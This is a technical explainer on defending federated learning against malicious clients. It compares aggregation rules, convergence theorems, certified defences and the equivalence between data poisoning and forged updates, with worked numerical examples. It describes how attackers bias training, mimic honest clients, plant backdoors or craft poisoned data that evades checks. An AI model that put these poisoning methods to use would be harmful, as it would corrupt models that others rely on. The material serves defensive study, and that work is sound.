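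The guarantee for Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, so tolerating one attacker takes at least five clients, and a group of 100 can include up to 48 attackers. Most of the computation goes into comparing every pair of updates, which takes about $n^2 d$ operations. With 5,000 phones, each round requires about 12.5 million comparisons of full model updates.

Krum uses only one client's update and wastes the rest. Multi-Krum instead averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. With $m = 4$, it averages the four honest updates and returns exactly 1.0. According to *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026), practitioners clearly prefer Multi-Krum to Krum.

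The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates, without squaring:

$$F = \arg\min_v \sum_i \lVert x_i - v \rVert.$$

With squared distances, this formula would give the mean. Without the square, an update has the same influence at any distance, so an attacker gains nothing by sending 100 instead of 2. For a single parameter, the rule gives the ordinary median, here 1.0. For more parameters there is no closed formula, so the server approximates the answer in repeated passes of about $nd$ operations each. The rule tolerates any minority of bad clients. *Byzantine Gradient Descent*, the method in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017), first averages clients in groups to reduce noise. But one bad client spoils its group's average, and Yin and colleagues point out that the method fails if every group contains one.

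*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) argues that the total distance between updates is a poor way to detect malicious ones in large models. Suppose honest updates differ by about 0.1 in each of a million parameters. Any two are then about $0.1 \times \sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 100$ apart. An attacker who sends the honest average plus 70 in one parameter is about as far from the honest updates as they are from one another. Krum can therefore select this update, although honest clients differ by only about 0.1 in that parameter.

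In the paper's remedy, Bulyan, the server first runs Krum repeatedly to select $n - 2f$ updates. For each parameter, it then averages the $n - 4f$ selected values closest to their median, which removes the 70. Bulyan needs $n \ge 4f + 3$, or seven clients for one attacker, so it can't run on the five-client example. It takes about $n^2 d$ operations.

### Clipping

Norm-bounding keeps every client but limits the length of each update to a threshold $M$:

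$$F = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i x_i \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert x_i \rVert}\right).$$

With $M = 1.2$, the server clips the attacker's 100 to 1.2, and the mean is 5.2/5 = 1.04. Whatever bad clients send, they can contribute at most $\delta M$ to the average in either direction, which is 0.24 here. But if the attacker sends −1.2, the mean falls to 2.8/5 = 0.56, and the model makes only about half the progress it should.

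Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, reduced this leeway by measuring length from a reference point $v$, normally the previous round's result. Their rule, centred clipping, is

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_i (x_i - v) \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v \rVert}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the clipping radius. Take $v = 0.9$ and $\tau = 0.2$. An update of 100 then counts as 1.1, and the result is 1.02. An update of −1.2 counts as 0.7, and the result is 0.94 instead of 0.56. The server can repeat the step from the new $v$, but one step was often sufficient in the team's experiments.

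| Rule | Fifth client sends 100 | Fifth client sends 0.7 | Approximate cost | Bad clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.8 | 0.94 | $nd$ | None |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 | $nd\log n$ | Fewer than half |
| Trimmed mean, $k=1$ | 1.03 | 0.97 | $nd\log n$ | Up to $k$, below half |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 | $n^2d$ | $2f+2<n$ |
| Multi-Krum, $m=4$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | $n^2d$ | Fewer than half |
| Geometric median | 1.0 | 1.0 | $nd$ per pass | Fewer than half |
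| Bulyan | Needs 7 clients | Needs 7 clients | $n^2d$ | $n \ge 4f+3$ |
| Norm-bounding, $M=1.2$ | 1.04 | 0.94 | $nd$ | No cut-off; harm grows with $\delta$ |
| Centred clipping, $v=0.9$, $\tau=0.2$ | 1.02 | 0.94 | $nd$ per step | Proof covers up to 10% |

### A small bias passes

An attacker who sends 0.7 instead of 100 does less harm but is harder to stop. Both clipping rules leave 0.7 unchanged and return 0.94, the same as the plain mean. The trimmed mean drops 0.7 as the smallest value, but it also drops the honest 1.1, so the result is 0.97. The median stays at 1.0, but only because two honest clients happened to send exactly 1.0. If they had sent 0.98 and 1.02, the honest average would be the same, but the median would be 0.98.

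A stricter threshold could exclude 0.7, but the server cannot determine whether that value comes from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data. The most effective published attacks exploit this ambiguity by using updates that fall just within the limits a rule accepts.

With a bias of 0.06 in one round, the model still moves in the right direction, but the bias becomes a problem near the end of training. Suppose the attacker always stays 0.3 below the honest average $h$, and no update is long enough to clip. The server's result is $h - 0.3/5 = h - 0.06$, which reaches zero when $h$ is still 0.06. Training then stalls short of the optimum, and more rounds with the same rule won't remove this error.

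### What the convergence theorems guarantee

A convergence theorem limits how far training can end up from a good model. Yin and colleagues proved an unusually explicit one. They assumed that each client holds $N$ examples, that all examples come independently from the same distribution, and that less than half the clients are bad. The bad clients may know everything and work together. If the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum (in technical terms, it is strongly convex), the distance from the trained parameters to the best ones is of the order of

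$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{N}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nN}}$$

for the trimmed mean, with an extra $1/N$ for the median. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on these two terms, apart from constants and logarithms.

The first term is the attackers' influence and the second is ordinary statistical error. With 100 clients, 100 examples each and 10% attackers, both terms are 0.01. With 10,000 clients and still 10% attackers, the statistical error falls to 0.001 but the attackers' term stays at 0.01. Adding clients therefore doesn't reduce the attackers' term if their share stays the same, but adding data per client does, because it makes honest updates more alike.

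Besides an honest majority and similar data, such theorems assume that the honest updates have bounded variance, meaning a limit on how widely they spread. Without that limit, an honest client could send almost anything and no bad update would stand out. Yin and colleagues also require a limit on how lopsided the gradients are for the median, and a stricter limit on extreme values for the trimmed mean. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) notes that without these extra conditions, the error of both rules grows with $\sqrt{\delta d}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, while the best estimators achieve $\sqrt{\delta}$. For a model with a million parameters, the two rates differ by a factor of 1,000.

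The formal conditions can exclude realistic models altogether. Yin and colleagues' theorem for the median requires, among other things, that

$$\delta + \sqrt{\frac{d \log(\cdots)}{n(1-\delta)}} < \frac{1}{2},$$

where the logarithm grows slowly with the amount of data. This means there must be more than four clients for every parameter, so a model with a million parameters would need over four million clients in every round. Even their own experiment did not meet this condition. They trained a digit classifier with about 7,850 parameters on 40 simulated clients, two of which had reversed labels (0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on). Plain averaging reached 76.8% accuracy, compared with 88.0% without the attack. The median still reached 87.2% and the trimmed mean 86.9%.

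The guarantees are weaker for neural networks, whose loss is not bowl-shaped. The theorems show only that training reaches a region where the gradient on honest data is small, and a model in that region may be good or mediocre.

### Honest noise and momentum

Honest updates differ even when all clients draw their data from the same source, because each client computes its gradient on a different sample. An attacker can hide a bias within this noise. The noise also limits Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum, which applies only where the length of the true gradient exceeds $\eta\sqrt{d}\,\sigma$. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of honest gradients in each parameter, and $\eta$ is a factor that depends on $n$ and $f$. For five clients and one attacker, $\eta$ is 4.24. The honest updates in the example have a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the guarantee no longer holds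 once the true gradient falls below about 0.3. For 100 clients with 20 attackers, $\eta$ is about 36.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that this weakness extends beyond Krum. They proved that on some learning tasks, however long training runs, any rule that uses only the current round's updates leaves an error of at least order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The theorem applies to the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, the geometric median and Bulyan. Attackers can send updates that look like ordinary noise in each round but are always biased in the same direction. A server that keeps no record of each client's past updates can't detect this bias.

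Their remedy is momentum, a running average that each client keeps of its own gradients. If client $i$ computes gradient $g_{i,t}$ in round $t$, it sends

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\, g_{i,t} + \beta\, m_{i,t-1}.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. Independent noise largely cancels, so the standard deviation of honest updates in the example eventually falls from about 0.07 to about 0.016. A constant bias does not cancel, so an attacker who always sends 0.7 goes from about four standard deviations from the honest average to about 18. The attacker can respond with a smaller bias, but that does less damage.

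With momentum and a suitable rule, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds shrinks roughly like

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n} + \delta\right)}.$$

This does go to zero, so under the theorem's assumptions the attackers can only delay training, though the delay can be long. With 1,000 clients, the bracket is 0.001 if there are no attackers and 0.011 if 1% of them are attackers, so reaching the same bound takes 11 times as many rounds.

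Their proof for centred clipping gives a much weaker guarantee. When the fraction of attackers $\delta$ is at most 10%, it bounds the squared error by $4000\,\delta\rho^2$ after enough steps, where $\rho$ is the typical distance between two honest updates. At 10% attackers, this allows an error of 20 times that distance, which is worse than picking one honest client at random. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant, and the rule did far better in practice. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it came close to attack-free accuracy under two sophisticated attacks, one with 5 bad clients out of 25 and the other with 11.

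Momentum depends on two conditions that federated learning often fails to meet: clients must take part repeatedly, and the attackers must remain the same clients. A phone may join only once in a training task. If attackers can change identities each round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is practical for hospitals but hard for anonymous phones.

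Momentum also doesn't cancel lasting differences between honest clients. If one hospital treats mostly children, its updates will be skewed in the same direction every round because of who its patients are, and averaging over time won't remove that skew. Such differences impose their own limits on every aggregation rule.

### Results from 2024 to 2026

For years Multi-Krum had less theory behind it than the rule it usually replaced. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof in 2017 for a slow version that runs Krum again after each selection, and left open the usual version, which averages the $m$ lowest scores at once. Bareilles and colleagues have now proved that it is robust. They measure a rule by its worst-case squared error relative to the variance of the honest updates:

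$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup_{x,\,S} \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2}.$$

Here $S$ is any group of $n - f$ clients that might be the honest ones, and $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of their updates. A smaller coefficient gives a better guarantee, both for the aggregation step and for the whole training run.

For 100 clients with 10 attackers, their formulas put Krum's coefficient between 1.20 and 6.56, and that of Multi-Krum with $m = 90$ between 0.50 and 2.62. The best earlier upper bound for Krum was 6.75. The ranges overlap, so they suggest but don't prove that Multi-Krum is better in this case. No rule can have a coefficient below 0.125. In the five-client example, the bound guarantees that Multi-Krum's result is within 0.15 of the honest average, whatever the fifth update is. That guarantee is useful when the fifth update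 is 100, but when it is 0.7, the guarantee allows a larger error than plain averaging produces.

In *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?*, Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues (2025) keep the median and the trimmed mean but change their input. In their system, FoundationFL, the server finds the largest and smallest value of each parameter across the client updates, then picks the update that lies farthest from both extremes. It adds copies of that update to the set and applies the median or trimmed mean. The copies make the set of updates more uniform, which reduces the influence of outliers. Fang and colleagues prove that, with an honest majority and some further assumptions, training under attack converges with high probability to the model it would have reached without the attack.

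The five-client example shows a possible weakness. When the fifth client sends 0.7, the extremes are 0.7 and 1.1, so the server copies 0.9. Adding five copies makes the median 0.9, whereas the plain median is 1.0. The example is a harsh test because it has only one parameter, and in a large model one extreme value has little effect on which update the server copies. Attackers still have some influence over the choice. Fang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot access the added updates but may know the rule and every client's update, which is enough to work out which update the server will copy.

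Robust rules may not always be worth using. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, consider attackers who can change their labels but otherwise follow the training procedure. They assume that each poisoned client's gradient stays within a distance $A$ of the honest average, and prove this for a simple type of classifier. Since only a share $\delta$ of the clients is poisoned, the plain mean is off by at most $\delta A$, however much the honest clients differ. The error of a robust rule depends on those differences, because the rule may discard or shrink honest updates that look unusual. Peng and colleagues prove that when the differences are large enough, the mean has the smaller error bound and no rule can do better by more than a constant factor.

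Attestation reduces model poisoning to data poisoning, so an operator with reliable attestation and very different clients may do better with a plain average than with Krum. Without attestation, the assumption about $A$ fails because a client can send 100.

### Why a convergence theorem does not rule out a backdoor

Convergence theorems measure a model by its loss or gradient on honest clients' data. A backdoor's trigger rarely occurs in that data, so a model with a backdoor can have the same loss there as one without and satisfy the same theorem. Karimireddy and colleagues accordingly describe backdoors as "orthogonal to the training attacks discussed here".

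The bowl-shaped case is a partial exception. If there is only one best model and the trained parameters are guaranteed to be very close to it, the trained model must behave almost like the best one on all inputs, including those with a trigger. There is no such guarantee for neural networks, which have many different parameter settings with nearly the same loss. The attacker only has to steer training towards one that contains the backdoor.

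A limit on the error in each round doesn't guarantee protection against backdoors either. It restricts how far the server's result can be from the honest clients' average, but an attacker may need only a small change in the right direction, repeated over many rounds. The size of the change needed depends on the model and the trigger, so only experiments can show whether a given rule stops a given backdoor.

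### Certified defences

Certified defences offer a guarantee about predictions instead of parameters. Khan and colleagues list CRFL, Ensemble FL and FLCert as examples. A certificate is a proof that the model's prediction for a particular input would stay the same even if up to a certain number of clients were malicious. It covers both ordinary inputs and those with a backdoor trigger, provided the server can certify them.

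The simplest way to obtain one is to split the clients into separate groups, train a model in each group, and let the models vote. One version of FLCert works like this. A malicious client can corrupt at most the one model that its group trains. If the leading answer has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up has $v_2$, each corrupted model can narrow the gap by at most two votes. The answer is therefore safe against $m$ malicious clients if

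$$m < \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}.$$

Suppose an operator divides 1,000 clients into 50 groups of 20, and each group trains its own model. For a certain scan, 38 models answer "benign" and 12 answer "malignant". Each malicious client can change only its own group's vote, which narrows the 26-vote gap by two, so 12 malicious clients could not have changed the answer but 13 could have produced a tie. This holds regardless of how the clients attack, how similar their data are or which aggregation rule each group uses, but it doesn't show that "benign" is correct.

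Even a unanimous vote certifies the answer against only 24 malicious clients, or 2.4% of the federation. More groups would raise this limit, but each model would then learn from fewer clients and probably be less accurate. If clients' data differ a lot, the groups' models also disagree more often, which narrows the vote margin and weakens the certificate. A federation of ten hospitals could form five groups of two and certify a unanimous answer against two malicious members. But if models trained on only two hospitals' data aren't good enough, the hospitals gain little from federating.

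Ensemble FL trains each model on a random subset of clients, and subsets can overlap. If 1% of a large federation is malicious, a subset of 20 clients has about an 18% chance of including an attacker. Around 18% of the models may then be corrupt, so the leading answer is guaranteed to win only if it leads by more than 36 percentage points. With subsets of 100 clients, about 63% of the models may be corrupt, and no lead is large enough for a guarantee.

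CRFL trains only one shared model. In each round, the server clips the model's parameters and adds random noise. To make a prediction, it creates many noisy copies of the final model and takes a vote. If the attack moved the parameters only slightly compared with the noise, it cannot have changed the vote by much. The certificate covers attacks up to a limited size, which includes the number of malicious clients, how much of their data they poison and how large the trigger is. More noise raises the limit but makes the model less accurate. Because the server estimates the vote from a finite number of copies, the certificate holds only with high probability, for example 99.9%.

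These certificates are useful only if the operator has good reason to think there are fewer attackers than the certified limit. This is plausible for a consortium of known banks. On an open platform, someone could exceed the limit of 24 in the 1,000-client example by registering 30 fake phones, and the vote would not reveal it.

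## Theory: proven limits when honest clients differ

Suppose five honest clients train a model with one parameter. Three of them send an update of 1 and two send −2. The mean is −0.2, which is the right answer if every client counts equally. The median is 1, which has the wrong sign, and it would still be 1 if the two minority clients sent −200. Krum, set to tolerate one attacker, also returns 1, because each update of 1 has two identical neighbours. If the two minority clients are children's hospitals and the other three treat adults, both the median and Krum fit the model to adult patients.

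When honest clients' data differ, so do their updates. Researchers call these differences heterogeneity. It is the main obstacle to robust aggregation because robust rules give less influence to unusual updates, some of which come from honest clients with unusual patients.

### Robust rules can fail without an attacker

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured the problem on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They made some digits much rarer than others and divided the images among 20 simulated clients, all honest. The median reached 97.7% accuracy when every client had a similar mix of digits, but only 80.4% when the clients held different digits, while plain averaging still reached 98.8%. The models trained with robust rules had learned only the two or three most common digits. Computing each update from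 more examples doesn't help because, like momentum, it reduces only random noise.

An attacker can exploit this without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, which the same paper introduces, every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. Suppose six honest clients send 1, 1, 1, −2, −2 and −2, which average −0.5. One attacker who copies a 1 moves the median to 1. The server could spot an exact duplicate, but the attacker can add a little noise so that the copy looks like another honest update. With 5 mimics among 25 clients holding different digits, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3%. Plain averaging reached 92.7%, since each mimic adds only one extra copy of an honest update to the average.

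### The error that no rule can remove

A better rule can reduce these failures but not eliminate them. Suppose nine clients send 0 and a tenth sends 10. If the tenth is an honest specialist hospital, the honest average is 1. If it is an attacker, the honest average is 0. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it must return the same result. A result of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 either way, and any other result is wrong by more in one of the two cases.

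Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a theorem about whole training runs. For any training algorithm, there are sets of clients for which

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(\hat w) \rVert^2 \ge c\,\delta\,\zeta^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,[\mathcal{L}(\hat w) - \mathcal{L}^*] \ge c\,\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

Here $\hat w$ is the trained model's parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss of the honest clients, $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ is its gradient and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is its lowest possible value. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over any randomness in the algorithm, and $c$ is a positive constant. As before, $\delta$ is the compromised fraction and $\mu$ measures the curvature of the loss. The constant $\zeta^2$ is an upper limit on heterogeneity, measured as the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and $\nabla\mathcal{L}$.

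In the ten-client example, $\delta$ is 0.1. If all ten clients are honest, $\zeta^2$ is (9 × 1 + 81)/10 = 9, so $\delta\zeta^2$ is 0.9. The unavoidable squared error is 0.5² = 0.25, a little more than a quarter of $\delta\zeta^2$. If the hospital sent 20 instead of 10, both $\zeta^2$ and the unavoidable squared error would be four times as large. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds or the server's computing power. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) states the same limit as $\frac{f}{n}G^2$, with $f$ attackers among $n$ clients and $G$ in place of $\zeta$.

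The theorem describes the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues also found a way around it. Suppose the honest clients' disagreement shrinks as training proceeds:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{G}} \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_i(w) - \nabla \mathcal{L}(w) \rVert^2 \le B^2\, \lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}(w) \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of honest clients, $\mathcal{L}_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $B$ is a constant. At the best model the right side is zero, so all honest gradients must be zero too. This can happen if the model has enough parameters to fit every client's data at once. Towards the end of training the honest updates then agree, an attack stands out, and training can reach the optimum.

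The proof requires $B^2 < 1/(60c'\delta)$, where $c'$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule and $\delta$ is the fraction of clients that are attackers. With $c' = 1$ and 10% attackers, $B$ must be below about 0.41, so a typical client's gradient may differ from the average by at most 41% of the average's length. That is a strict condition for hospitals with different patients. If two hospitals give the same scan different diagnoses, no model of any size can fit both.

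### Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing

Many robust rules do much worse than the lower bound requires. Allouah and colleagues proved that, if every client computes its gradient on all its data, the final squared gradient is at most $4\kappa G^2$ plus a term that vanishes with more rounds. Here $\kappa$ is a rule's worst-case squared error relative to the variance of honest updates. To match the lower bound, $\kappa$ has to shrink in proportion to the share of attackers, as it does for the trimmed mean. For Krum, the median and the geometric median, $\kappa$ stays roughly constant however few attackers there are, which is consistent with their failure when there are none.

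Two methods address this by making the updates more alike before the server applies a robust rule. In bucketing, Karimireddy and colleagues shuffle the clients at random, divide them into buckets of $s$, average the updates in each bucket and apply the rule to those averages. If 12 of 20 honest clients send 1 and the other 8 send −2, the mean is again −0.2 but the median is 1, an error of 1.2. With buckets of two, each bucket averages 1, −0.5 or −2, and in about 92% of shuffles the median of the ten averages is −0.5, which reduces the error to 0.3.

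Bucketing reduces the variance between honest inputs by a factor of the bucket size $s$, but one attacker can corrupt a whole bucket. With 20 clients in buckets of two, four attackers can corrupt at most 4 of the 10 buckets, which the median tolerates. With buckets of three, they can corrupt 4 of 7, which is a majority. If the operator chooses $s$ to suit the number of attackers, bucketing brings the error of Krum and the geometric median to the same order as the lower bound. The proven bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor equal to the number of parameters, though the researchers suspected that this came from their method of proof.

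In the MNIST experiments with different digits on different clients, buckets of two gave these accuracies:

| Rule | No attackers | No attackers, bucketing | Mimic attack | Mimic attack, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

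Centred clipping hardly needs this help, because it keeps every client's update and shortens only those far from the reference point. However, the operator must choose a clipping radius, and the right one depends on how much honest clients differ.

Allouah and colleagues object that an unfavourable shuffle in bucketing can leave the rule with bad inputs. Their alternative, nearest-neighbour mixing, is deterministic. The server replaces each update with the average of the $n-f$ updates closest to it, including itself, and then applies a robust rule. In the opening example with $f = 1$, each update of 1 becomes (1 + 1 + 1 − 2)/4 = 0.25, and each −2 becomes (−2 − 2 + 1 + 1)/4 = −0.5. The median is now 0.25 instead of 1. It still has the wrong sign, but its error falls from 1.2 to 0.45. Finding the neighbours takes about $n^2d$ operations, as many as Krum.

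They proved that mixing changes a rule's coefficient from $\kappa$ to at most

$$\kappa' = \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1).$$

This bound has the optimal order, but its constant limits when it helps. With one attacker among 100 clients, a coefficient of 6 falls to at most 0.57. With ten attackers, the bound is 6.2, which is no improvement on 6.

In simulations, mixing helped even with many attackers. The team trained on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them malicious, and very uneven data. They ran five attacks against each rule and reported the worst result:

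| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Bucketing made the geometric median worse. Mixing was best in every row, but its accuracy was still about 20 points below the 98% that averaging reached without attackers. These figures somewhat overstate how well all the methods would do in practice, because they are the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, and an operator under attack might not know when to stop.

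### When poisoned data can replace forged updates

The lower bounds allow attackers to send any update. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, proved that in one type of federated learning, an attacker who can only poison data can do as much harm as one who can send any update.

Their theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps a model of its own as well as contributing to the shared one. Training minimises

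$$\sum_n \mathcal{L}_n(\theta_n, D_n) + \lambda \sum_n \lVert \rho - \theta_n \rVert^2,$$

where $\theta_n$ is client $n$'s own model, $D_n$ is its data, $\rho$ is the shared model and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the two pull on each other. Each client sends the server the gradient of its penalty term with respect to $\rho$. With this penalty, the best shared model is the average of the clients' own models.

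The theorem states that if a forged-gradient attack can steer the shared model to some target, a poisoned dataset can bring the model as close to that target as the attacker likes, and vice versa. It assumes convex (bowl-shaped) losses, a constant learning rate and a forged gradient that converges to a fixed value. It also assumes local PAC* learning, which means that any client that supplies enough honest data ends up with nearly the model it wants, whatever the others supply. The paper proves this property for linear and logistic regression.

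For example, suppose three honest clients have so much data that their own models stay at 1, and an attacker wants the shared model to be 3. At 3, each honest client sends a gradient of $2\lambda(3-1) = 4\lambda$, so the attacker can hold the shared model there by forging a gradient of $-12\lambda$. An honest client whose own model was 9 would send the same gradient, since $2\lambda(3-9) = -12\lambda$. The attacker therefore invents inputs, labels them as a model with parameter 9 would, and follows the training program. With enough of this data, local PAC* learning ensures that the attacker's own model ends up close to 9, which brings the shared model close to $(1 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 3$.

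Farhadkhani and colleagues tested this with a linear classifier on MNIST. Ten honest clients held 6,000 images each, and one attacker wanted the shared model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. The attacker made artificial images close to the boundaries between digits, where a label gives the most information about the boundary's position. With 2,000 of these images against 60,000 honest ones, the attacker achieved the complete relabelling.

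The result limits what an operator can expect from attestation, which checks that a client ran the correct code, because a data poisoner can hand over its whole dataset and prove that it performed every step as instructed. Attestation greatly limited hospital A in the three-hospital example because A had 100 real records and could change only their labels. A client that can invent both inputs and labels may be able to do nearly as much damage while running the approved program.

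Other checks can still help. A range check inside the attested program would reject the artificial images, because some of their pixel values were outside the valid range. A second version used only valid values and worked as well, but needed far more images. A cap on examples might hinder that version, though a cap of 6,000 would not have affected the one with 2,000 images. The team also replaced the squared distance in the penalty with the plain distance, which limits any client's pull on the shared model to $\lambda$. The forged-gradient attack then failed to take control in their experiment.

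Deep neural networks generally lack the property the theorem requires, because many parameter settings compute the same function, so no single setting is best for a client. The theory still applies roughly to fine-tuning a network's last layer with the other layers fixed, if the attacker can create inputs that produce chosen values inside the network. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who keep changing their updates in response to what they see.

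Because the two attacks are equivalent in this setting, limits proved for one also apply to the other. With $F$ attackers among $N$ clients, no algorithm can guarantee a shared model closer to the average of the honest clients' preferred models than $F/(N-F)$ times the largest distance between any two of those models. With 10 attackers among 100 clients, the limit is one ninth of that distance, even if the attackers only poison data.

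### When plain averaging does better

The equivalence theorem seems to conflict with Peng and colleagues' argument for plain averaging when attackers change only labels. Their argument relies on $A$, the limit on how far a poisoned gradient can be from the honest average. This limit follows from how a simple classifier learns. For each example, the gradient is the input multiplied by the gap between the label and the predicted probabilities. A false label changes the gap, which always lies between −1 and 1, but doesn't change the input.

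Let $\xi$ be the largest distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. Apart from constants, the squared error that remains after long training is at most $\delta^2A^2$ for the mean, and no algorithm can guarantee less than $\delta^2\min(A^2, \xi^2)$. The earlier lower bound has $\delta$ where this one has $\delta^2$, but the two agree because $\xi$ measures the most unusual client instead of the average one. In the ten-client example, $\delta^2\xi^2$ is 0.81, close to the 0.9 for $\delta\zeta^2$.

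If each honest client holds a single class of examples, $\xi$ is about as large as $A$. Honest clients then look as unusual as poisoned ones, so a robust rule gains little by excluding any of them. The bound is $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$ for the trimmed mean and $\delta\xi^2$ for centred clipping. With 10% of clients poisoned, these are about 1.6 and 10 times the bound for the plain mean. With 40% poisoned, the trimmed mean's bound is 25 times the plain mean's.

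The main experiments used a small neural network trained on MNIST, with one of ten clients poisoned. That client swapped the labels 0 with 9, 1 with 8, and so on. The experiments varied the share of its labels that were false and a parameter $\beta$ that controls how similar the clients' data are, where a small $\beta$ means very different data. LFighter, a defence designed for false labels, groups similar gradients and discards the group that looks poisoned.

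| $\beta$ | False labels | Mean | Trimmed mean | Centred clipping | LFighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.8% | 94.4% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 83.3% | 80.5% | 83.1% | 94.5% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 91.6% | 78.7% | 86.8% | 83.1% |
| 0.03 | 100% | 83.1% | 75.1% | 81.5% | 94.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 85.1% | 72.6% | 82.8% | 81.6% |
| 0.01 | None | 94.6% | 80.1% | 91.6% | 86.8% |

The mean did best at every level of poisoning when $\beta$ was 0.01, including with no false labels, where the trimmed mean lost more than 14 points. But at $\beta = 0.1$ with every label false, LFighter beat the mean by 11 points. When clients are similar, the choice of rule hardly matters. The experiments therefore support averaging when clients are very different or poisoning is partial, but not as a general defence against false labels. None of the rules did well in the fifth row, probably because the poisoned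 client held most of the examples of some digit, leaving few honest examples to learn it from.

### How far each attacker can push

The two theorems are compatible because they assume attackers with different powers. Peng and colleagues let the attacker put false labels on existing inputs. Their limit on $A$ is proportional to the size of the inputs, so it would mean little if attackers could make inputs arbitrarily large. Farhadkhani and colleagues let the attacker choose inputs of any size, and they prove that in linear regression a single invented data point can move the shared model to any target. When there are many clients, the point has to be enormous, so a basic outlier check could flag it, but the attacker can achieve the same effect with many ordinary-sized points.

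In Peng and colleagues' setting, a client sends the average gradient over its records, so 10,000 false labels have no more influence than 100 if the records are similar. In the personalised setting, the losses of all the records add up, so a client with more data can keep its own model further from everyone else's. With a squared penalty, this lets it pull the shared model as far as it wants.

Suppose one of ten clients is malicious and the other nine send updates that average 0. If false labels can produce an update of at most 4, the overall average is off by at most 0.4. If invented data can produce an update of 1,000, the average can be off by 100. Preprocessing therefore partly determines whether an operator can safely average updates. An attested program that checks inputs and a server that limits each client's weight can keep a data poisoner closer to the first case.

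### Whether protection against forged updates is excessive

If realistic attackers can only poison data, defences against arbitrary updates might seem unnecessarily cautious. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, proved that these defences are not excessive in the worst case. They allow $f$ of $n$ clients to train on completely arbitrary data and show that any algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can be left with an error of order

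$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}.$$

They then show that the trimmed mean, combined with momentum on each client, achieves an error of this order even if the attackers forge their updates. The stronger attacker therefore worsens the best possible guarantee by at most a constant factor. The proof covers non-convex losses only if a small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum, which is not true of neural networks in general. The result doesn't contradict the case for averaging, because arbitrary data can distort training more than false labels can.

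Farhadkhani and colleagues also compare concentrated and scattered poisoning. If, in addition, $b$ of the $m$ records on every client are bad, the best achievable error is of order

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\left(\frac{f}{n}\,\zeta^2 + \frac{b}{m}\,\sigma^2\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of gradients within one client's data. Suppose 100 clients hold 100 records each, and 500 records are bad. If five clients hold all of them, the error is of order $0.05\,\zeta^2/\mu$. If every client holds five, it is of order $0.05\,\sigma^2/\mu$. When clients differ more from one another than records do within a client, the concentrated attack is worse. By this measure, spam that reaches everyone's phone does less harm than the same amount of bad data on a few phones.

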